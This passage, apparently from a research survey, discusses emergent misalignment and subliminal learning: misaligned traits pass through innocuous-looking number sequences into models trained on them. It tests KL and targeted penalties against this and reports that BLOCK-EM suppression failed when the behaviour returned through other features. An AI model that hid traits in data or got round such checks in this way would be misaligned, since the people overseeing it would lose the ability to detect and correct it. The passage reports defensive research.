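The protection from a KL penalty may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues in which a small amount of further training without the penalty made narrow misalignment spread again. The original model seems to influence where it spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. They used the internal activity that those questions produced before the fine-tuning, in the pretrained model as well as the chat model. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on existing tendencies, but it doesn't prove that the misbehavior was already there.

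### Subliminal learning and a targeted penalty

Data can carry evidence for a trait without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, a model with a hidden instruction, such as to be malicious or to love owls, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on these numbers acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures the evidence in each sequence as its log probability with the hidden instruction minus its average log probability under neutral instructions. The average evidence per sequence equals the average KL divergence between the first model's outputs under the hidden instruction and under the neutral ones. The average evidence is therefore positive whenever the instruction changes the numbers at all, and small amounts can add up over thousands of sequences.

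Most of this evidence seems to have no effect on other models. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on its own malicious sequences, selected for strong evidence, 45% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. When they trained one model on a different model's sequences, the rate was below 1% in all six pairings from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on up to 10,000 of its own malicious number sequences, with different weights on a KL penalty. The misaligned rate is the share of valid answers that a larger Qwen model judged misaligned, based on 20 answers to each of eight questions. Task accuracy covers only the number sequences used in training, so it doesn't measure general ability. All figures are averages over three runs.

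| Method | Misaligned rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL weight 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Targeted penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Raising the KL weight steadily reduced the trait, but it also lowered accuracy, because the penalty applies to every departure from the original model, including those unrelated to malice. The standard deviations are 3 to 5 percentage points at the stronger settings, so it is uncertain whether the targeted penalty or the largest KL weights gave the lower misaligned rate. The difference in accuracy is much clearer.

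The targeted penalty uses a fixed set of questions with prepared answers, some of which show the trait. Before training, the team measures how the hidden instruction changes the original model's log probabilities for these answers and combines the changes into a single score. Every five training steps, they recalculate the score for the model in training. The penalty is zero while the score stays within a narrow band around its starting value and grows with the square of the distance outside it. Training can therefore change the model without penalty in ways that keep the score inside the band.

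In Llama, this method lowered task accuracy by about four percentage points in the experiments on animal preferences. Unlike a KL penalty, it also requires engineers to know in advance which trait to look for. And a model may acquire the trait in a way that the score doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues point to BLOCK-EM, a method that blocks selected internal features associated with emergent misalignment. It suppressed the misaligned behavior in short training runs, but the behavior later returned, apparently through other features.
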